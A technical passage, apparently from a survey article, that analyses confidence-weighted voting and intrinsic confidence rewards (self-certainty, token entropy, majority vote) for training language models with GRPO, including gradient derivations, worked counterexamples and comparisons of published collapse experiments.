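Confidence-weighted voting works better when the weights differ enough to change the result. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer et al., 2025) describes Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC), which applies a softmax to the N confidence scores and uses the results as vote weights. A temperature parameter controls the spread of the weights, much as *p* does in Borda voting. High temperatures make the weights nearly equal, while at low ones the most confident response determines the result. Taubenfeld et al. tuned the temperature for each model and confidence measure on 10% of the questions, which requires some labels.

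The study tested four scores on four datasets and nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters. For two of the scores, the model is asked to state its confidence, either as 0 or 1 or on a scale from 0 to 100. The third, *P(True)*, also asks for a 0 or 1 but uses the probability the model gives to "1". The fourth, the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, is the only one that needs no extra prompt.

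| Score | Calibration error | Pairs ranked correctly | Responses saved at N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The third column shows how often a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one to the *same* question. The last column compares CISC with unweighted voting. With P(True), 10 weighted responses did as well as 18.6 unweighted ones.

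The best-calibrated of the four scores was the least useful for voting, while the scores that ranked more pairs correctly saved more responses. Four scores are a small sample, but this is direct evidence that selection depends on how well a score ranks responses to the same question, not on its calibration. At N = 10, accuracy rose by a modest 0.8% in relative terms with the geometric mean and 1.1% with P(True). Self-certainty wasn't one of the scores tested.

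*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepConf, which scores each response by its average token confidence over either the last 2,048 tokens or the least confident 10% of sliding windows. It can then keep only the highest-scoring tenth of responses for a weighted vote. Fu and colleagues drew 512 responses per question from a pool of 4,096 and repeated this 64 times.

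Weighting the votes by average confidence, without discarding any, changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points across 14 combinations of model and test set. Keeping only the tenth of samples with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens had much larger effects. It was more accurate than majority voting in 11 combinations and less accurate in three. On HMMT 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, DeepSeek-8B's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 83.9%, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 92.9% to 88.9%.

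The least-confident-window version was less reliable, with seven gains, five losses and two ties. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* found that this measure's ability to separate right from wrong traces first falls and then rises as the window gets longer. Fu and colleagues warn that relying on very few responses can backfire if the model is biased toward a wrong answer.

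### No common ranking

The published gains aren't comparable, because the experiments differ in almost everything that affects them.

| Method | Models | Responses per question | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty, best-of-N | Llama, 8B | 64 | Majority vote | 6.7 points lower on MATH |
| Borda vote, *p* = 1.2 | Llama, 8B | 64 | Majority vote | 0.7 points higher on MATH |
| Step-by-step self-certainty | Qwen and Llama, 0.5B to 3B | 2 to 8 per step | Majority vote of 2 to 8 | Equal or higher in several cases |
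| EDIS-weighted vote | Qwen, 1.5B | Probably 128 | Vote weighted by self-certainty | 8.9 points higher |
| CISC with P(True) | Nine models, 2B to 123B | 10 | Majority vote | 1.1% higher, relative |
| DeepConf, top tenth by final tokens | Reasoning models, 8B to 120B | 512 | Majority vote | From 4.0 points lower to 14.3 higher |

EDIS has one of the largest gains, but it was tested on a small model where unweighted voting does poorly, and the competing method gives each response a nearly equal vote. CISC has one of the smallest gains, but that gain is averaged over nine models and four large datasets, so it is probably the most dependable figure here. Several of these methods also use labeled questions to set a parameter. A fair ranking would test every score on the same responses, with the same spread of vote weights, and include response length as a baseline.

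### Does good selection predict a good reward?

One reason to expect a connection is that best-of-N and GRPO both need a score that ranks responses to the same question. If the score ranks the original model's responses no better than chance, it gives training no useful initial direction. The geometric mean of token probabilities, at 59%, provides a weak but real signal by this standard.

Gui and colleagues note that a model fine-tuned on best-of-N responses would, with perfect training, reproduce the best-of-N distribution, so its accuracy would match that measured in the selection experiment. In practice, they saw only marginal improvement from this fine-tuning, in experiments on human preferences rather than confidence.

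Reinforcement learning repeats the selection process, so a score that improves accuracy at first can later reduce it. Suppose that the model in the invented example learns to reproduce its best-of-8 output perfectly, and best-of-8 is then applied to the new model. The second round selects the best of eight outputs that are each already the best of eight, so two rounds are equivalent to best-of-64 and three to best-of-512. Accuracy rises from 51% to 66% after one round, then falls to 22% after two and almost to zero after three. A researcher who tested the score only at N = 8 would have recommended it as a reward.

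Training moves in smaller steps, and the scores change along with the model, so the decline could come later or not at all. A penalty for drifting from the original model would also slow it. But the reward doesn't limit how far the model can move in total, whereas best-of-64 stops at a divergence of 3.2 nats from the original model. Selection would be a better guide to training if N were large enough to cover the expected movement, but the number of samples needed grows roughly exponentially with the divergence. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 responses per question.

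Majority voting beat self-certainty in every comparison with checkable answers, so it should also be the better reward on mathematics if selection accuracy carries over to training. It may not carry over, because rewarding the majority answer makes the model's popular errors more common, whereas selection doesn't change how often they occur.

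## What policy optimization does with each reward

Each training update changes the same probabilities that are used to compute the confidence score. The average reward can therefore rise either because the model writes high-scoring responses more often or because the same responses now score higher. The usual training methods are designed only to make high-scoring responses more frequent. For token entropy and self-certainty, this restriction changes what the model learns.

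### The gradient when the reward is a constant

Let *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*y*) be the probability of response *y* for a model with parameters *θ*, and let *r<sub>θ</sub>*(*y*) be its score. The expected reward is the sum of *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*y*) *r<sub>θ</sub>*(*y*) over all responses. Applying the product rule, and writing ∇*p* as *p* ∇log *p*, gives

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla r_\theta(y)]$$

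The first term is the *policy gradient*, which makes responses more likely in proportion to their reward. The second, called the *direct term* here, changes the scores themselves. When rewards come from an answer key, the direct term is zero because the reward for a given response doesn't depend on *θ*, so standard programs leave it out. A confidence score does depend on *θ*, but a program that treats the computed score as a constant still leaves out the direct term.

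For summed log-probability, omitting the direct term makes no difference. That term is the average of ∇log *p*(*y*), which equals the gradient of the sum of all response probabilities. The sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The policy gradient is therefore the exact gradient of E[log *p*(*y*)], which is the negative of the response entropy *H*(*Y*).

Summed token entropy has the same expected value as summed negative log-probability, by the chain rule, so their full gradients also agree. But the direct term for token entropy isn't zero. The entropy at a position is the same whichever token is sampled there, so on average a token's credit depends only on the entropy at later positions. The policy gradient therefore favours tokens that lead to contexts where the rest of the text is predictable to the model, but it doesn't sharpen the distribution the token was sampled from. The same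 is true of self-certainty and probability disparity, although "predictable" means something different for each.

| Reward | Direct term | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | Zero | None |
| Average log-probability | Gradient of the expected value of 1/*T* | Removes a small push toward shorter responses |
| Response probability | Equal to the policy gradient | Halves the update but keeps its direction |
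| EMPO's answer share | Equal to the policy gradient | Halves the update but keeps its direction |
| Majority vote | Zero unless the winning answer changes | None while the winner stays the same |
| Token entropy, self-certainty, probability disparity | Changes the current distribution | Leaves only the preference for high-scoring later contexts |

The length term in the second row is tiny for ordinary responses, since 1/*T* is 0.002 at 500 tokens. Dividing by length matters more for token entropy, where a token can also raise the reward by starting a long, predictable passage that lowers the response's average entropy.

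### A reward for low entropy that raises entropy

Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, the second is c or d with equal probability, and after B it is always e.

| Response | Probability | Log-probability | Negative summed token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A c | 0.45 | −0.80 | −1.02 |
| A d | 0.45 | −0.80 | −1.02 |
| B e | 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.33 |

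For the first token, the policy gradient for A's logit is +0.14 with log-probability as the reward, which makes A more likely, and −0.06 with token entropy, which makes B more likely. The direct term accounts for the 0.20 difference, because it would make the model more certain of A, which is already the most likely token.

If training on the token-entropy reward continues, the response entropy first rises from 0.95 to 1.10 as A's probability drops to two thirds. It then falls to zero as the model comes to always write B, a response it originally wrote one time in ten.

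Agarwal and colleagues tested both halves of this gradient as separate methods. Besides EM-RL, they propose EM-FT, which fine-tunes the model to lower the token entropy of its own outputs. Only EM-RL uses reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it uses REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. When outputs are freshly sampled and scores are summed, EM-FT follows the direct term, and EM-RL with the token reward follows the policy gradient. The two add up to the gradient of EM-RL with the sequence reward. In the example, EM-FT favours A and the token version of EM-RL favours B.

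Papers on "entropy minimization" may therefore use quite different updates. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), for instance, minimizes token entropy directly, so its results are limited evidence about token entropy as a reward.

### The one-token test

The omission is easiest to see when a response is a single token. Every sample then comes from the same next-token distribution. Take the "7 + 5 =" example and suppose that eight samples contain "12" five times, "13" twice and "2" once. The token entropy is 0.95 for all eight, and the self-certainty is 0.55 for all eight. Every reward equals the group mean, so every GRPO advantage is zero. (The spread is zero too, and programs usually add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

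| Sampled token | Copies | GRPO advantage, log-probability | GRPO advantage, token entropy or self-certainty | Slope of self-certainty for the token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 5 | +0.71 | 0 | +0.39 |
| "13" | 2 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.01 |
| "2" | 1 | −2.12 | 0 | −0.16 |

A log-probability reward favors "12" because it is the most likely token. Differentiating self-certainty would also raise the probability of "12", as the last column shows. But a constant self-certainty reward provides no learning signal in GRPO, whether "12" is right or wrong.

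Suppose the last token of a long response could be either "12" or "13". Token entropy and self-certainty are the same whichever token is sampled, and only log-probability gives a higher reward to the more likely one. Token entropy and self-certainty can therefore improve answers only through earlier choices, such as a line of reasoning that makes later tokens more predictable.

### Do published methods differentiate the score?

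The published descriptions suggest that the main methods treat the score as a constant. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* replaces the external reward in GRPO's advantage with self-certainty and keeps the rest of the algorithm. He et al. implemented their five intrinsic rewards in the reward module of veRL, a training framework. A score computed there would normally enter the update without a gradient.

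The paper by Prabhudesai and colleagues is less clear about whether the reward is held constant. RENT uses negative token entropy as a GRPO reward, which suggests that it is. But the written objective is the expected reward, and the full gradient of that objective includes the direct term. Equations rarely mark which quantities a program holds constant, so a reader has to check the code. The one-token test is a quick way to do this. If the program holds the score constant, a self-certainty reward without a drift penalty should leave the model unchanged, apart from rounding noise. If the distribution steadily sharpens, the program is differentiating the score.

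Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch* that token entropy, self-certainty and average log-probability are partly equivalent as rewards because they all reduce the model's entropy. Their first proposition is that rewarding low token entropy is equivalent to minimizing the policy's entropy. This is true of the objective, but the A-and-B example shows that an update that treats the reward as a constant can initially increase entropy.

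The proof for self-certainty has the same gap. It differentiates the score with respect to each logit, obtains the slope *p<sub>j</sub>* − 1/*V*, and moves the logits in that direction. Entropy falls because the slope is larger for more likely tokens. This argument holds for direct ascent on self-certainty, but GRPO omits the slope when it treats the reward as a constant.

Entropy fell steadily under all three rewards in the training runs in *No Free Lunch*. This may be because unlikely tokens tend to make the text after them less predictable, so the contexts that score well usually follow likely tokens. The network also shares its parameters across contexts, so learning to write predictable text more often may sharpen its distributions in other contexts. Both explanations are compatible with the gradients above, but they are empirical claims about language models and don't follow from the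 definitions of the rewards.

### The best response to a fixed reward

Many training methods add a penalty for drifting from a reference model *p*<sub>0</sub>, usually the model before training. For one prompt, the objective is

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

where *β* sets the weight of the penalty. If the rewards are fixed, the best distribution is

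$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

with *Z* chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute *p*\* into the objective, which becomes β log *Z* − β KL(*p* ‖ *p*\*). Only the divergence depends on *p*, and it is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *p*\*.

When the reward is the summed log-probability, computed once from the reference model, the exponential becomes *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*)<sup>1/β</sup>. The optimum is then the original distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/*β* and rescaled. For *β* = 1 the power is 2, so three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have squares of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Power sampling with an exponent of 2 targets the same distribution without training.

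The table compares other rewards on the same example, assuming that each response is a single token and a different answer.

| Reward, *β* = 1 | First response | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Log-probability | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Response probability or answer share | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Majority vote | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Token entropy or self-certainty | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

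The majority-vote reward multiplies the winner's odds by *e* and leaves the ratio between the other two answers at 3 to 2, while the log-probability reward widens the gaps between all three.

For longer responses, answer-level rewards such as EMPO and the majority vote multiply the probabilities of all traces that reach the same answer by the same factor, so those traces keep their relative probabilities. Log-probability, a token-level reward, also shifts probability toward the likelier traces among those that reach the same answer, even when they differ only in wording.

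A reward based on the model's own probabilities changes as the model is updated. If the score and the reference are both updated after each round, the power doubles every time, and the probability of the likeliest response goes from 0.50 to 0.66, 0.87 and 0.98. If only the score is updated and the reference stays at the original model, the power settles at *β*/(*β* − 1) when *β* is greater than 1. At *β* = 2, this again gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At *β* = 1 or below, the optimum puts all the probability on the likeliest response, so a penalty this light doesn't prevent collapse to one output.

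*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* and *No Free Lunch* both used *β* = 0.005, which is a very light penalty. Neither combined it with summed log-probability, so the threshold of 1 doesn't transfer directly. The default runs by He and colleagues used no penalty, so the formula for *p*\* doesn't apply to them.

### Averaging changes the exponent

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens *T* changes the optimum to

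$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\,1 + 1/(\beta T)}$$

The exponent now depends on the length of each response, so the update no longer sharpens the distribution in the ordinary sense. For example, a response of two tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of 0.25, and one of ten tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of 0.107. With *β* = 0.1, the exponents are 6 and 2, and raising the probabilities to these powers gives 0.00024 for the short response and 0.0115 for the long one. The short response was 2.3 times as likely as the long one before the update, but the long one is 47 times as likely afterwards.

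The short response's probability shrinks more because its exponent is larger. With *β* = 1, the exponents are 1.5 and 1.1, and the short response remains more likely. The penalty's weight therefore determines which response ends up more likely, whereas with a summed score it would only determine the size of the likelier response's lead.

### One formula for most of the rewards

He and colleagues write most of these rewards in a common form based on *cross-entropy*, the average of −log *p* when another distribution *q* supplies the weights:

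$$r = \psi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \mathrm{CE}(q_i, p_i)\right), \qquad \mathrm{CE}(q, p) = -\sum_j q_j \log p_j$$

The sum runs over the token positions. For answer-level rewards, it has a single term for the distribution over answers. The *anchor* *q* determines which probabilities affect the reward. The sign *σ* is +1 if the reward should rise with the cross-entropy and −1 if it should fall. The transformation *ψ* is an increasing function, so it changes the spacing of the rewards but not their order.

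| Reward | Anchor | Sign | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Uniform over the vocabulary | + | Shift by a constant |
| Token entropy | The model's own distribution | − | None |
| Average log-probability | The sampled token | − | None |
| Response probability | The sampled token | − | Exponential of the sum |
| EMPO's answer share | The sampled answer | − | Exponential |
| Majority vote | The sampled answer | − | Exponential, in a limit |

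For the majority vote, He and colleagues first sharpen the distribution over answers until the most likely answer has all the probability. The exponential is then 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. Their list of intrinsic rewards includes probability disparity, but their table has no row for it.

The formula is convenient for comparing definitions, but it doesn't show that the rewards train a model in the same way. It leaves out how the score depends on the sampled token, and that dependence determines what the policy gradient does.

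### Testing the monotonicity proposition

He et al. use the common form to argue that every reward with *σ* = −1 sharpens the model. Their proposition states that the more probable of two responses also gets the higher reward, a property they call *reward-confidence monotonicity*. If it held, each update would favour the responses that were already more probable, and their rewards would then rise further.

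The two-token and ten-token responses are a counterexample. The short one is more probable (0.25 versus 0.107) but has a lower average log-probability (−0.69 versus −0.22). In the proof sketch, the reward is an increasing function of log *p*(*y*). This is true of response probability but not of average log-probability, which also depends on response length. Token entropy breaks the rule even when responses have equal length, as the earlier example with "So" and "Wait" showed.

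Answer-level rewards satisfy this condition only for answers, not for whole responses. In the three-trace example, the most probable response gives answer A, but B wins the vote, so that response gets no reward. The sketch avoids this case by comparing a response in the winning group only with less probable responses outside the group.

He et al. exempt self-certainty from the proposition. This leaves response probability and summed log-probability, which rank responses identically, as the only rewards in the table that satisfy the proposition as written.

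The same problem affects the third proposition in *No Free Lunch*, which covers average log-probability. Its proof relies on entropy falling when the reward and log *p*(*y*) have a positive covariance, and assumes that dividing by length keeps the covariance positive. Suppose a model has three two-token responses with probability 0.25 each and two ten-token responses with probability 0.125 each. Each long response is less probable than each short one but has a higher average log-probability, −0.21 against −0.69, so the covariance is negative. Training first raises the response entropy from 1.56 to 1.61, the value at which all five responses are equally likely, and then lowers it.

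These counterexamples show that averaged rewards may concentrate a model's output on responses that had low probability under the original model. They don't show that the output fails to concentrate eventually. The conclusion of He et al. that intrinsic rewards amplify existing preferences is therefore well supported for response probability and voting, but not for averages.

### The convergence theorem for majority voting

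For the majority vote, He and colleagues prove a stronger result. Let *m* be the total probability of all responses that reach the majority answer. With the reward fixed, the optimal update changes this share to

$$m^* = \frac{m\, e^{1/\beta}}{m\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - m}$$

Here the reference is the model at the start of the current step, not the original model. A real update covers only a fraction of the distance from *m* to *m*\*, which He and colleagues call the step efficiency, *η*. The next step starts from the higher share. According to the theorem, *m* approaches 1 geometrically, meaning that the remaining share 1 − *m* eventually shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step.

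The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout and that each update increases *m*. The second assumption is too weak as stated in the main text. If *m* goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.65, 0.675 and so on, with each gain half the previous one, it increases forever but never passes 0.7. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that *η* never falls below some positive minimum, which rules out such a sequence. The theorem's rate, *e*<sup>−1/β</sup>, also requires every update to reach the optimum. Otherwise convergence is slower.

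He et al. call the limit a "deterministic policy", but only its answer is deterministic. In their formula, the limit keeps all the original traces that lead to the majority answer, in their original proportions, so the theorem gives no reason to expect identical wording or shorter reasoning.

The theorem was checked by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per step. The table shows the percentage of responses that gave the majority answer.

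| Problem | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 13 | 39 | 91 | 99.8 |
| 187 | 7 | 18 | 80 | 99.0 |
| 262 | 15 | 40 | 90 | 99.4 |
| 122 | 11 | 34 | 84 | 98.5 |

The majority answer never changed, and its share rose at each of the first ten steps. On problem 146, the share of responses giving other answers fell from 8.9% at step 20 to 0.2% at step 50, or by about 12% per step, which fits geometric convergence. On problem 187, the "majority" answer initially appeared in 7% of responses, only slightly more often than the next answer, but after 50 steps almost all responses gave it.

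The check used far larger groups than ordinary training does. He and colleagues sample eight responses per question by default, which they consider reasonably stable. Suppose the most likely answer has a probability of 0.4, the second most likely has 0.3, and the rest is spread over many answers. In a sample of eight, the second answer gets more votes than the first about 29% of the time, and the update then favours the second. When the top answers are close in probability, chance in the first few steps may decide which one becomes dominant.

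In a second check, He and colleagues computed the majority rewards once, for eight responses to each of 1,024 questions, and then made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on three other test sets dropped to zero. They take this to confirm that the optimum for a fixed reward is reachable. However, the formula treats every question separately and preserves the traces behind each winning answer, so it can't explain the loss of accuracy on other questions. The loss probably comes from the parameters the questions share, which the theory leaves out.

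### What GRPO's scaling adds

All these results use the raw reward, but GRPO divides it by the spread of rewards in the group, so tiny differences in confidence can produce advantages as large as those from rewarding right answers over wrong ones.

When rewards come from an answer key, a question stops affecting training once all the sampled responses are correct, because their rewards are equal. Confidence scores still differ among those responses, so a question the model has mastered keeps producing full-sized advantages from differences that may reflect only wording or rounding error. Majority voting avoids this problem because its advantages are zero when all the answers agree.

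Dividing by the spread also gives extra weight to questions whose responses have nearly equal scores, so even with summed log-probability as the reward, GRPO no longer follows the gradient of the average response entropy. GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, at least in the version that *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* uses. A token in a 1,000-token response therefore has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response with the same advantage.

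The drift penalty weakens as well. If *s* is the standard deviation of the scores in a group, dividing the reward by *s* has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying *β* by *s*. For average log-probability with *β* = 0.005 and 500-token responses, the exponent in the optimum is 1.4 with the raw reward, but 9 with the reward divided by a standard deviation of 0.05. As training makes the responses more alike, *s* shrinks and the penalty weakens further, unless the program increases *β*.

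Response probability has the opposite problem. Dividing by the exact standard deviation would turn even its minute values into advantages of ordinary size. But the program adds a small constant to the standard deviation, and if that constant is 10<sup>−6</sup>, it is far larger than rewards of around 10<sup>−13</sup>, so the advantages shrink to around 10<sup>−7</sup>. Only groups with at least one very short or almost certain response would then produce a noticeable update, so the constant could strengthen this reward's bias toward short text.

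## Training experiments that compare the rewards

The gradients suggest that the rewards should change a model in different ways, but we can't predict from them how a real network will respond. Four groups have each tested this by training models on several rewards under one set-up: He and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues in *No Free Lunch*.

| Study | Starting model | Training problems | Responses per problem | Rewards compared |
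|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | About 17,000 in mathematics | 8 | Self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability, response probability, majority vote |
| Jin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6,753 in programming | 16 | Self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability, probability disparity |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | 7,500 in mathematics | 8 | Self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability |
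| Agarwal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B; Eurus-2-7B-SFT for code | 35,000 in mathematics, 25,000 in programming | 4 | Summed token entropy, summed log-probability, answer share |

Qwen3-1.7B-Base is a *base model*, meaning it has only been pretrained on text. The DeepSeek model is a *distilled* model with the same kind of network, but it learned to write long reasoning traces from 800,000 worked samples. This difference probably explains a good part of the disagreement between the studies.

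### Five rewards on a base model

He and colleagues trained on DAPO-17k, a collection of mathematics problems, with 64 problems per step, so one pass through the data takes about 266 steps. They tuned the settings for each reward separately so that a poor setting would not decide the comparison. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23, with 32 responses per problem.

For the confidence rewards, they also tracked how often the highest-scoring of the eight training responses was correct (best-of-8 accuracy on the training problems) as the model changed.

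Self-certainty and the majority vote degraded most slowly. Neither collapsed within one pass through the data, and both kept higher test accuracy than the other three rewards. Response probability made the model write overly brief answers. Token entropy and average log-probability made it write repetitive text, which increased its certainty but not its accuracy. These outcomes fit the scores' biases toward short and repetitive text.

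Early in training, using the majority vote as the reward matched or beat training on the correct answers on all three tests. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell. He et al. then combined all the settings that had delayed the fall, but the model still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the training data.

### What tuning changed

The tuning runs varied one setting at a time. Self-certainty responded differently from the other confidence rewards in almost every case.

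| Change | Token entropy, average log-probability, response probability | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature of 1.2 instead of 1 | Much later collapse | Entropy stays high, accuracy is lower |
| More updates per batch of responses | Earlier collapse | Little effect |
| 16 or more responses per problem | Earlier collapse | Little effect |
| Drift penalty with β = 0.005 | Little benefit, eventual collapse | Little benefit, no collapse |

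The majority vote behaved mostly like the three rewards in the middle column. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and within 220 with 16, but lasted the whole pass with eight or fewer. Larger groups collapsed sooner even though they give a more reliable vote. He and colleagues think this is because a clearer majority speeds up the concentration on one answer.

The number of updates per batch had the largest effect. With one update per problem instead of one per 64, the majority-vote run collapsed within 20 steps. The later updates in a batch use stale rewards, computed from an older version of the model.

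He and colleagues report that self-certainty improved the model very little. Accuracy neither collapsed nor rose much at any group size they tried. This may explain why self-certainty looks very robust in this table, since any reward that barely changes a model will do well in a test of stability.

They attribute the robustness to self-certainty's comparison with the uniform distribution. That can't be the whole explanation, because token entropy is also a divergence from uniform, with the arguments reversed, and training with it collapsed. The weight that self-certainty gives to very unlikely tokens seems more likely to explain the robustness. If that part of the score has little to do with which responses GRPO can favour, the updates may largely cancel out.

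### One problem at a time

He and colleagues trained the same base model separately on each of 25 random problems from MATH-500, with average log-probability as the reward. Each run lasted 100 epochs, with eight responses per update. They checked whether the model's greedy answer had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Training changed whether the model's answer was right on only three of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the kind of answer it already gave, whether right or wrong.

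The outcome mostly depended on whether the response with the highest reward was correct. On the two problems that the model learned to solve, that response was usually correct even while the greedy answer was still wrong. On the problem that the model lost the ability to solve, the highest-reward response kept switching between correct and incorrect. Training on a confidence reward can therefore correct a wrong answer, but only when the reward already ranks a correct response first.

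In a follow-up, the model trained on one of six problems whose highest-scoring response was mostly wrong, yet its greedy answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. He and colleagues conclude that reinforcing errors on one problem can still help on another. However, these are the same two problems that had gone from wrong to right in the 25-problem experiment, so the model may already have been unusually close to answering them correctly. A fairer test would use problems chosen without knowledge of that result.

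The size of the training set also affected collapse. In majority-vote runs of 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Jin and colleagues also tried a small training set, the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench v5, with their four confidence rewards. Response length stayed steady until about step 70, but accuracy under self-certainty still fell from 16% to 10%. For these rewards, a training set of that size therefore delays collapse rather than preventing it.

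### Four rewards on programming problems

In their main experiment, Jin and colleagues trained the distilled model for up to 200 steps of 64 problems each, with no drift penalty and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. One pass through the training problems takes about 105 steps. For comparison, they trained a model with ordinary GRPO, using test cases to check each program. This model reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench v5 at step 100. The models trained with confidence rewards all peaked earlier and then declined.

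| Reward | Best accuracy | Step | Final accuracy | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 16.6% | 30 | 13.9% | 160 |
| Self-certainty | 15.2% | 50 | 9.3% | 200 |
| Average log-probability | 15.1% | 50 | 13.9% | 170 |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% | 40 | 13.3% | 150 |

Token entropy's peak is 1.2 points above the GRPO result, but this is weak evidence that token entropy worked better. Each figure averages four responses to 279 problems, so the standard error is about one point. Choosing the best checkpoint after the fact also inflates the peak. The drop to 9.3% under self-certainty, however, is far too large to be noise.

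GRPO's advantage is clearer in evaluations that allow longer responses. With a limit of 16,000 tokens at step 80, GRPO solved 17.9% of problems on the first try, compared with 14.7% for average log-probability and 14.0% for token entropy. The gap didn't narrow with eight tries, which raised these figures to 30.8%, 26.9% and 26.5%.

Shorter responses explain a lot of the decline. Between steps 10 and 100, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 under the four confidence rewards, while GRPO's responses still averaged about 5,300. Under the confidence rewards, the density of words associated with reasoning also fell from 12.5 to between 4.2 and 5.3, and the repetition ratio rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030.

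Jin and colleagues then tested whether 40 further steps of GRPO with test cases could repair the damage. The self-certainty model reached 15.1% when this training started from step 50, close to the result of training from scratch, but only 12.5% from step 80 and 12.0% from step 105. The token-entropy model recovered better, reaching 14.8% from step 105. The rewards therefore differed in how much of the model's ability could still be recovered, despite the similar lengths at step 100.

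### Larger models and random rewards

The same group repeated the comparison on two larger models and ran the 1.5B model again with a limit of 16,000 tokens. On the 1.5B and 7B models, they added a control that assigned rewards at random. The table shows first-try accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5.

| Model | GRPO with test cases | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18.5% | 14.5% (probability disparity) | 15.2% |
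| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 41.5% (self-certainty) | Not run |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.1% | 17.1% (probability disparity) | 15.5% |

The random reward did slightly better than the best confidence reward on the 1.5B model. It also beat all four confidence rewards on AIME 2024, scoring 27.5%. On the 7B model, Jin and colleagues describe it as comparable to the confidence rewards. Its 15.5% comes from a test with a longer token limit than the other two figures in that row, though the limit made little difference to GRPO. Random rewards contain no information about the response, so these results suggest that the confidence rewards contributed little or did harm.

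The big exception is Qwen3-4B, where self-certainty beat GRPO by 6.9 points and kept its lead until step 105. The 4B model was much better at these problems, and its most confident responses were probably right more often. Jin and colleagues suggest that confidence rewards become effective once a model is large enough, but size alone can't be the reason, because the larger 7B model's responses collapsed.

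The advantage also didn't extend to other tests. On LiveCodeBench v6, which contains newer problems, self-certainty scored 26.3% and GRPO 26.5%. On AIME 2024, they scored 62.9% and 64.7%. A random-reward run on this model could have shown whether the 41.5% came from self-certainty or whether almost any update would have produced it.

The token limit may be part of the explanation. A model that often runs out of tokens before finishing its program will score higher if it learns to write less. This would also explain the early gains of the 1.5B model, whose responses averaged 7,300 tokens under a limit of 8,192. Many of them must have reached the limit, so even slightly shorter responses would let more of them finish.

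### When confidence no longer separates right from wrong

After about one pass of training, Jin and colleagues sampled eight programs for each LiveCodeBench v5 problem and checked whether correct programs still scored higher than incorrect ones. They measured the separation with the *rank-biserial correlation*, which rescales the AUROC so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect separation.

All four scores separated correct programs from incorrect ones better in the model trained with GRPO than in the model trained on self-certainty. They also separated them less well in the models trained on the other three confidence rewards than in the GRPO model. Confidence had risen for both correct and incorrect programs, and the two distributions overlapped more.

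Adding the same amount to every score leaves the rank-biserial correlation unchanged, so the uniform rise that Jin and colleagues blame can't be the cause. The scores of the correct and incorrect programs must also have moved closer together relative to their spread. That would happen if confidence rose more for the incorrect programs than for the correct ones, or if the model started writing every program in the same short, predictable style.

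The comparison is between two trained models, so some of the difference may come from GRPO having improved the separation. It also pools programs from all the problems, so the result reflects differences in difficulty between problems as well as the ranking of responses within each one. Measuring best-of-8 accuracy on each problem before and after training would show more directly whether the reward had stopped distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones.

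### Summed rewards with early stopping

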